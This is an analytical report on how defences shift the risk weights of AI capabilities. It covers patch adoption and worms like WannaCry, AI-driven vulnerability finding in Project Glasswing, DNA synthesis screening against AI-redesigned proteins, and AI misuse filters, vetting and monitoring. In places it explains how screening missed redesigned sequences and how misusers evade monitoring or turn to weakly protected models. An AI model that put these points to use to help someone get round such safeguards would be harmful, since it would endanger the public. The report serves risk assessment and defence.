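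The model also gives a weight for speed. Each day an attacker saves in building the exploit adds exposure equal to the share of machines still unpatched on that day. On day 30, that share is 52% with a 32-day median and 62% with a 43-day median. If the slowdown Verizon measured applied to all machines, it would have raised the day-30 weight of building exploits quickly by nearly a fifth.

The model assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch, which is too optimistic. If one machine in ten never gets it and the rest follow the 43-day median, an exploit ready on day 30 gives an average of 68 days of exposure per machine over the first year, instead of 38. Half of that exposure comes from the machines that are never patched, and patching the others faster would not reduce that half.

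The weights also depend on whose machines are attacked. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites a May 2026 Reuters report that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was considering giving government agencies three days instead of two weeks to fix flaws already under attack. If agencies met that deadline on every machine, an exploit that took a week to build from a patch would be useless against them, but it would still work against a dentist's office that updates twice a year.

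### WannaCry and the worm model

WannaCry is the best-known attack on machines that had not installed an available patch. It was a worm, which is malicious software that spreads between machines without further work by the attacker. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked an exploit for that flaw, which the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry used the exploit in May, about two months after the patch, and encrypted files on machines around the world. A second worm, NotPetya, used leaked exploits in June.

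In the exposure model, between 28% and 39% of machines are still open to attack after two months. The model uses recent patching speeds, so these figures don't measure how many machines were open in 2017, but they suggest that a similar worm could still infect many machines.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours. They argue that, in the worst case, either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to its code.

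The people behind WannaCry got their exploit from a leak, so they didn't need to be able to develop one. While that exploit still worked on millions of machines, a better exploit developer would have added little to the danger, so exploit development carried less weight than the skill of writing the rest of the worm. It regained its weight as owners installed the patch, because developing an exploit became the obstacle again.

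Halstead and Righetti built their risk model around this obstacle. They call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code on the machine remotely, gives at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. They consider developing one the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy or encrypt data. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed, and in many cases judged it at least ten times as hard as the other tasks. The 2017 leak supports this view, because two major worms appeared within two months of elite exploits becoming freely available.

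From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Defenders therefore helped make the ability to produce elite exploits a bottleneck. In 1998 many hackers would not have needed an AI system that could produce such exploits, but today it would remove the main thing that stops them.

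To estimate how much harm such a system would add, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The survey rounds ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each. They compared a baseline without further AI progress with a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with AI help. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI model, and it had no safeguards.

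Halstead and Righetti estimated the harm AI adds in two ways. First, they combined estimates of how many attackers could launch a worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. This gave roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added expected damage from the first major worm alone. They also asked for direct estimates of the overall risk. With AI, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm in 2026 that causes $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

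These numbers are better evidence for a large effect than for its exact size. The sample was small, and respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level criminals are. They had also read an earlier version of the report, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. The rise in damage isn't a risk weight, because the scenario involves a large jump in capability, not a small improvement.

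If owners patch slowly, a hacker can get an elite exploit by building it from the patch, without finding a new flaw. An exploit stops being elite once fewer than 10 million machines remain open to it. In the exposure model, an exploit for a flaw that affects 100 million machines stays elite for 143 days after the patch if the median time to patch is 43 days, for 106 days if it is 32, and for 17 days if it is 5. A hacker who needs three months to build the exploit would finish in time in the first two cases and far too late in the last.

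The model does not cover worms that change their own code after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 preprint, describes a laboratory worm that generates its attacks as it spreads. A single patch would probably not stop such a worm, so patching could affect the weights less than it did for WannaCry.

The median superforecaster expected an AI system with the scenario's abilities to arrive around 2029, and the median expert expected one around 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better than earlier systems at developing exploits.

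The median survey respondent expected that giving vetted defenders the model four months before everyone else would reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic began a programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

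Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers. The table compares Anthropic's tallies for 22 May, as quoted on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
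|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. In May Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public. That no longer explains the shortfall, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

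The tallies aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them in November, so the May total could include some. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But several maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they can't keep up, which suggests the backlog is real.

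Outsiders have questioned other parts of the data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of individual findings nearly five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some of the backlog may therefore be flaws that maintainers reasonably consider unimportant. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims, and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

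Neither critic gives a reason to think that repair is keeping up. AI now finds flaws in open-source software faster than people can check and fix them, so finding flaws is no longer the main limit on securing it. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, though this count includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

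Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they don't have to wait for overworked volunteers to accept outside reports. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a less capable model.

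The weights depend heavily on whether defenders are limited by finding flaws or by fixing them. Suppose a program has 100 serious unknown flaws, and defenders use AI to find 80 of them. If they fix all 80, an attacker who discovers one of the original 100 at random has a 20% chance that it still works, so the weight of finding new flaws falls by 80%. If they fix 12% of the 80, in line with Anthropic's November tally, about 90 flaws remain open and the weight falls by about 10%.

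Attackers with a similar AI model would probably tend to find the same 80 flaws. They would have almost nothing left to exploit if defenders had fixed all of them, but about 70 flaws if defenders had fixed only 12%. Early access for defenders therefore reduces the weight of finding flaws only to the extent that defenders fix flaws as quickly as they find them.

Fixing flaws creates a different problem, because every patch shows attackers where a flaw was. If defenders fix 80 flaws instead of 10, attackers have eight times as many patches to reverse-engineer. If the median time to install a patch is 43 days and attackers have an exploit ready in five, each patch leaves the average machine exposed for 57 days. During that time, much of the weight that finding new flaws has lost moves to building exploits from patches. If the median is 5 days, the average exposure is under four days per patch,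 and much less of the weight moves. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that many users may not have installed it.

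## How DNA synthesis screening changes the weight of biological capabilities

One of the main defences against biological attacks depends on the companies that make DNA to order. It requires far fewer people to act than a software patch, which protects people only once the owners of millions of machines have installed it. A customer sends a company a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters (nucleotides), and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all customers want the DNA for ordinary research, but the same service could supply genes for a dangerous virus or toxin.

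In synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with lists of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The US guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also asks suppliers to keep records of any sequences of concern they ship. It recommends the same checks for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

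Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that concern grew after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first guidance in 2010. The checks apply to anyone who orders from a supplier that screens, including people who used no AI and people who got round an AI model's refusal to answer biological questions.

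### Is DNA ordering a chokepoint?

If DNA ordering is a chokepoint for biological attacks, meaning a step that every pathway to an attack requires, better screening lowers the weights of all the other biological skills by the same proportion and does not change their ranking. If some pathways avoid DNA ordering, better screening raises the relative weight of the skills those pathways need.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, each with its own main barrier. "Tacit knowledge" here means practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

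| Stage | Main barrier |
|---|---|
| Ideation (planning) | Information |
| Acquisition of material | Physical access and screening |
| Enhancement of the agent | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Physical and operational |
| Evasion of detection | Institutions |

An attacker must complete every stage, but needs only one of several routes to acquisition. One route is ordering synthetic DNA, and others start from a stored culture or a natural sample.

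Anterola and colleagues also classify bypassing DNA screening as evasion, although screening is already a barrier to acquisition. An analyst who lowered the estimated chances of both acquisition and evasion after a new screening law would count the same defence twice.

Specialists disagree about how much the other routes matter. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from a Washington think tank, argues that engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets (ventilated enclosures for handling germs), and found none as promising. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

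Both can be right, because IFP is mainly concerned with engineered pathogens and Gronvall with dangerous pathogens in general. Someone who designs a new protein on a computer usually orders DNA to make it, while someone who wants an existing pathogen may have other sources. DNA ordering is therefore close to a chokepoint for new designs, but not for biological attacks as a whole.

An invented example shows how this affects the weights. Suppose an order for dangerous DNA succeeds 40% of the time and all other sources together succeed 10% of the time. An attacker who can try both gets a known agent in 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46% of cases. For a newly designed agent, ordering is the only source. If screening then stops three quarters of the orders that would have succeeded, ordering works 10% of the time.

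| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining a known agent | 46% | 19% | −59% |
| Chance of obtaining a newly designed agent | 40% | 10% | −75% |
| Weight of finding another source for a known agent | 0.60 | 0.90 | +50% |

The weight of the skills needed at the other stages falls by the same proportion as the chance of obtaining the material. Skills that help only with newly designed agents lose 75% of their weight, and skills that help only with known agents lose 59%. Screening therefore shifts relative weight from designing new agents towards working with known ones. If someone could also make the new agent by altering a natural one, as in Gronvall's objection, the gap between the two losses would be smaller.

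The ability to find another source gains weight, but an AI system may not help much with it. Obtaining a stored culture depends largely on physical access and the trust of the people who look after it, so the 50% rise could matter little in practice.

A gain in models' ability to help with acquisition would be hard to measure. Most biological tests of AI models cover planning and parts of enhancement. Anterola and colleagues list only one candidate test for acquisition, from OpenAI, and its method is unpublished. Models already score near the maximum on long-form planning questions, so a further gain there would be weak evidence about risk, however screening changes.

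### Redesigned proteins and the screening patch

Most screening software flags orders that closely resemble a known sequence of concern. AI protein-design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape, so a rewritten protein might do the same harm without resembling the original closely enough to be flagged.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-based test of this by researchers from Microsoft, screening companies and DNA suppliers. They used openly available design tools to produce more than 75,000 variants of proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools, some of which missed many variants. The researchers then worked with the screening tools' makers on patches. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of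 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the final tools caught on average 97% of the variants that computer models predicted were most likely to work.

Nobody made the variants in a laboratory, so it was unclear how many would have worked. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the US standards agency NIST, tested this using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Some redesigned proteins lost the original's activity even though their predicted structure was similar. The study concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Checking whether a redesign worked also took considerable time, skill and money.

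The finding raised the analyst's estimate of the weight of protein design, while the patch lowered the weight itself. Suppose someone can redesign a harmful protein so that it still works, and orders DNA from a supplier that screens. The weight of that skill is the share of working redesigns that screening misses, multiplied by the chance of getting through the rest of the pathway. The table leaves out the rest of the pathway. It assumes that the analyst at first believed screening caught everything, that unpatched tools missed 40% of working redesigns (an invented figure), and that patched tools miss 3%.

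| Period | Analyst's estimate | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 0 | 0.40 |
| After the finding, before the patch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the patch | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The rise in the estimate from 0 to 0.40 is a correction, since screening was just as weak before anyone noticed the flaw. The fall from 0.40 to 0.03 is drift, because the patch improved the screening itself. Few analysts could have followed both changes as they happened, because the project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years, according to Microsoft. An analyst who learned of the flaw and the patch together would have moved the estimate from 0 to 0.03 and concluded that little had changed.

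The laboratory result doesn't lower these weights. If few redesigns work, protein design causes little harm today, but any improvement in it still adds risk in proportion to the share that screening misses. Before the patch, protein design could therefore have had a high weight while causing little harm. The patch made future improvements less dangerous, at least while the 3% figure holds.

That figure probably won't hold indefinitely, because it comes from designs made with the tools of a particular period and the patched software still relies on similarity to known sequences. In a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched tools could recognise fragments of the redesigned genes. Two of the four did so reliably, and upgraded versions of the other two performed better than before. The researchers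 judged patched screening effective against widely used design tools, but warned that it would stop working if design tools could produce functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

Protein design would then regain its risk weight even if screening did not change. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a 2026 paper on a free screening system, expects a slower change, in which screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years while better protein design gradually undermines it. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may already have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and that screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that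 campaigns for screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

The likely next defence is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case, then moving to more complex functions. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues knew of no such system that was ready for use. Until one is ready, the risk weight of protein design depends on whether the makers of screening software can patch it as fast as the design tools improve.

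The weight of the ability to disguise a sequence also depends on how many suppliers screen, since a disguise gains a buyer nothing if the supplier doesn't screen. If the share of suppliers that screen doubled, its weight would roughly double too, because twice as many orders would go through a check that the disguise might defeat. IFP similarly ranks AI-enabled evasion below the more basic problem of suppliers that don't screen at all.

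### What the 2026 US policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main requirements:

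- Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will write the screening standards, verify the screening software and test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
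- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

Until now, analysts setting these weights have had to guess how well suppliers screen, because most of the evidence came from the suppliers' own voluntary declarations. Outside testing by NIST could replace part of that guess with a measured detection rate, but the agency's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

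The government will introduce the rules in stages over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027, about a year later than planned under the 2024 framework. That framework would have required screening of 50-nucleotide orders from 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but it took 18 months. An analyst who had lowered the weights in advance to match the 2024 timetable would have done so too soon.

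The policy also leaves large gaps. It doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States is not federally funded. Gronvall notes that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes the policy but warns that orders below the 50-nucleotide limit remain a weakness.

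Suppliers may choose to screen all their customers instead of running two systems. This has some precedent in a German supplier that, according to IFP, adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Customer checks are the expensive part, at about $14 per customer with a human reviewer, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut this to $1.18.

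Congress could extend the rules to everyone. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. A second bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. In GEN's *Open Letter* of June 2026, scientists, technology executives and former officials also called for mandatory screening.

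Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Who must screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

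The EU proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's yearly global revenue. Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority but has not yet required it. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and that a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. NSTM-6 directly covers only the federally funded part of that market.

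### How much partial coverage helps

IFP's goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen, and those suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders, then screening would stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous orders placed with randomly chosen suppliers.

That figure falls quickly if buyers know which suppliers don't screen, because they will order from one of those and screening won't stop them. If half of dangerous buyers know this, screening stops 36% of orders. Buyers who don't know can still try again after a refusal. The table shows how often screening stops a buyer who makes one attempt and a buyer who makes three, each at a supplier picked at random.

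| Suppliers that screen | One attempt | Three attempts | Buyer knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% | 90% on one attempt |

In IFP's own, more detailed model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. Repeated attempts help explain this pattern, which the table also shows for three attempts. The table probably exaggerates how much repetition helps an attacker, because an order that one supplier's software flags is likely to trigger another's too.

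The table also leaves out arrests. If half of all flagged orders led to an arrest, a buyer who kept trying against 80% coverage would eventually succeed only 44% of the time, compared with 100% if there were no arrests. Reporting flagged orders may therefore matter as much as refusing them.

IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that leads police to stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. This seems to conflict with IFP's finding that DNA screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage. The difference is probably that a thief who took a car with LoJack risked arrest, while a buyer who tries a DNA supplier that screens has often risked only a refusal. The comparison will fit better if the reporting rules in NSTM-6 lead to real investigations.

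NSTM-6 could also weaken the uncertainty about which suppliers screen, which IFP relies on. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the US health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Researchers need such a list to follow the rules, but IFP warns that it also shows people who want to evade screening which suppliers to avoid. The list would do less damage if many unlisted suppliers also screened, because a buyer still couldn't be sure which ones did not.

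Nobody has published a reliable figure for current coverage. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so the share that screens also depends on which suppliers an analyst includes. But IFP says several unpublished tests, run with government and industry, found current screening inadequate against determined buyers. The 72% is a target for 2030, so it should not go into an estimate of today's weights.

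### Whose pathways change, and when

NSTM-6 will change few pathways before October 2027. Some suppliers will probably improve their screening early to win approval, but buyers can still avoid it by ordering from other suppliers. An analyst estimating weights for December 2026 should therefore give NSTM-6 little credit, but should count the patches from Wittmann and colleagues wherever suppliers have installed them.

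From October 2027, the clearest change will be for people in federally funded laboratories. A graduate student who tried to order a dangerous sequence through a university account would face a verified check, and the university would risk losing its own funding. But such insiders may have the skills and access to use other routes, so screening removes only part of their chance of success.

AI companies worry most about novices without a laboratory post, because AI could supply the knowledge they lack. These novices are also the least likely to have another source of material, so they depend more on ordering DNA than experts do. Good screening would therefore sharply reduce the weight of AI help with planning and laboratory methods. But most novices don't buy with federal grants, so NSTM-6 affects them only if suppliers extend the checks to all their customers. Esvelt hopes suppliers will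 do so, which would also hinder skilled people working alone.

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to cut epidemic risk sharply, assuming the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The United States has no such general law in force, so risk estimates should not include that reduction yet. NTI's proposal would give the Commerce Department a year after a law passes to issue binding rules, so even if Congress acts early in 2027, a large change for private buyers in the United States is unlikely before 2028. In the EU, the timing will depend on when the Biotech Act is adopted and takes effect.

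Screening commercial DNA orders will take little weight away from AI capabilities that would help state weapons programmes, the attackers it affects least, because a government can make its own DNA or use pathogen collections it already holds. People who already own a benchtop synthesiser may also escape the new checks for as long as the machine works. An analyst should therefore estimate a separate weight for each kind of attacker, because a single average would hide how much more screening does against a novice than against a state.

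## How misuse filters and monitoring change weights

Unlike DNA screening, the safeguards on an AI model affect only the people who use that model. A capability score should show what the model can do without safeguards, but harm depends on what a particular person can get it to do. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both ask the same model for a working exploit. If the developer has vetted the hospital and refuses everyone else, only the hospital gets the exploit, even though the model's capability is the same in both cases.

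The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by whether they act during training, when the model goes into a product, or afterwards through monitoring. Most safeguards leave the capability in the model and make it harder to reach. Removing harmful material from the training data is an exception, because it aims to stop the model from learning the skill. If it works, the capability score falls, so an analyst who also lowered the weight would count the same safeguard twice.

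### The exposure factor

The number that Anterola and colleagues assign to each release condition is an exposure factor: the harm that AI adds under that condition, divided by the harm it would add with public access. A downloadable model gets a factor of 2, because anyone can copy it, modify it and build it into automated tools. For more restricted access, they break the factor down like this:

exposure factor = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage

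Access is the extent to which would-be attackers can reach the model, and capability kept is how much useful help they can still get past the filters. Throughput is how much they can use the model, and detection failure is the share of misuse that monitoring misses. Leakage covers ways around all these safeguards, such as stealing the model.

Suppose half of attackers pass an identity check, filters let through 40% of the harmful help, nothing limits use, monitoring misses half of the misuse, and leakage is 0.01. The factor is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.11. If the filters let through only 4%, the factor would fall to 0.02, and half of that would be leakage, which filters can't reduce.

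Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion a year in added harm from cybercrime, without accounting for defenders' use of AI. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring that harm below $1 billion. The $1 billion is only a rough benchmark, because it comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The 1.5% is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of all cybercrime damage that could be several times too high or too low.

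The exposure factors are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. For a public interface with safety filters, they range from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for the most skilled. When only vetted users have access, they range from 0.001 to 0.09. The table shows the resulting shares of added harm.

| Type of crime | Public access | With safety filters | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
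| Phishing and ordinary malware | 39% | 40% | 8% |
| Email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies | 34% | 34% | 37% |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | 27% | 25% | 51% |
| More advanced attacks | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Total added harm per year | $67.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $0.32 billion |

The filters cut total harm by 42% but barely change the share that comes from each type of attack. Vetting cuts total harm by more than 99% and nearly doubles the share from attacks on large companies. Under vetting, a skill that helps only with those attacks keeps nine times as much of its weight as one that helps only with phishing.

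Almost all of that shift comes from the assumption that an identity check stops 99% of petty criminals but hardly any state hackers. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference. To replace the guesses, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept false identities, how often filters fail and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts.

### Filters that protect some subjects better than others

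Like any uniform defence, a filter with the same exposure factor for every pathway lowers every risk weight by the same proportion. A filter that is strong on biology and weak on computer code changes the relative weights. In this invented example, the uniform filter lets through 27% of all misuse, while the uneven filter lets through 5% of biological misuse and 60% of all other misuse. The weights are in millions of dollars a year per point of skill.

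| Capability | No filter | Uniform filter | Uneven filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory advice in biology | 60 (60%) | 16.2 (60%) | 3 (11%) |
| Writing exploits | 30 (30%) | 8.1 (30%) | 18 (67%) |
| Writing scam messages | 10 (10%) | 2.7 (10%) | 6 (22%) |
| Sum | 100 | 27 | 27 |

The two filters reduce the sum of the weights equally. But a one-point gain in biology adds twice as much harm as a one-point gain in exploit writing under the uniform filter, and only a sixth as much under the uneven filter.

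Real filters probably restrict help with biological weapons more tightly than help with cyberattacks. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can block a lot of it without affecting many of them. Coding is harder to restrict because security engineers and criminals often ask for the same thing. If the developer blocks every request for an exploit, engineers can't use the model to test their own company's defences.

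A provider can get around this problem by judging the customer instead of the request. OpenAI did this in April 2026, when it rated GPT-5.5 as highly capable at hacking and launched its Trusted Access programme. Such vetting can lower the weight of exploit writing without taking the tool away from defenders. But Bengio and colleagues report large gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, so an analyst can be more confident about the direction of these changes than about their size.

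### How monitoring differs from filtering

A filter checks a request and, if it appears harmful, blocks it before the user gets an answer. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns, often across many sessions, and may find them only after the model has helped. The developer can then close the account, which interrupts the operation and delays the user. The risk of getting caught may also deter some people from trying.

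Monitoring is most effective against pathways that need many sessions. If it has a 2% chance of catching a misuser in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of catching them at least once rises with the number of sessions.

| Sessions needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 2% |

Under these assumptions, an AI model that can do a job in 10 sessions instead of 50 more than doubles the chance of finishing undetected. Monitoring therefore gives extra weight to the ability to do more per session, which a benchmark that records only success or failure doesn't measure. In practice the sessions aren't independent. Evidence builds up against a careless user, while someone whose requests look normal may stay undetected however long the job takes.

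Romance fraud is an example of a long pathway, because the criminal may have to write to each victim for weeks. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Cambodian operation that ran romance and investment scams. OpenAI also blocked new registrations, which matters because closing an account achieves little if the user can open another the same day.

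Influence campaigns also take many sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation built around a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI banned a group of accounts promoting it. A filter that judged each post separately would probably have missed the connection.

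Closing accounts stops only the part of an operation that depends on the model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees could have continued their work without ChatGPT.

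### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. It argues that AI adds more risk by making whole attacks faster and cheaper than by developing exploits at scale. That would support spreading weight over many hacking skills instead of giving most of it to exploit writing.

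However, the cases are a poor basis for estimating the weights. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. Only one involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that was a case of illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without permission. Better safeguards could explain why there weren't more, but so could fewer users or misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

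The main problem is that nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected. If a developer finds 50 operations, there may have been 60 or 5,000. A rise to 100 the next year could mean that misuse has doubled, which would be drift, or that detection has improved, in which case the earlier estimate needs correcting.

The cases developers find are also likely to be the longer ones. In the example with a 2% chance of detection per session, monitoring catches 64% of operations that take 50 sessions but only 2% of those that take one. If the two kinds were equally common, 97% of detected cases would be long ones. An analyst who based the weights on detected cases would give almost no weight to short operations, which monitoring does least to stop.

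Developers could estimate their detection rate by hiring testers to act out realistic misuse and counting how many they catch. The estimate would depend on how closely the testers resembled real criminals, but it would be better than a list of successes alone.

### The least protected model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly by company and by type of risk, so an attacker refused by one model could turn to another. The capabilities available to attackers therefore depend on the least protected model that can do the task.

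Even if a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, had a perfect filter against hacking, attackers could still use a downloadable model with no effective safeguards.

| Task | Closed model's success rate without the filter | Downloadable model's success rate | Points the filter takes away from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 55 |

The filter greatly reduces the risk from the hard task but only slightly reduces the risk from the easy one. If a new downloadable model raised the 5% to 60%, the filter would no longer reduce the risk from the hard task, even though the closed model and its filter had not changed.

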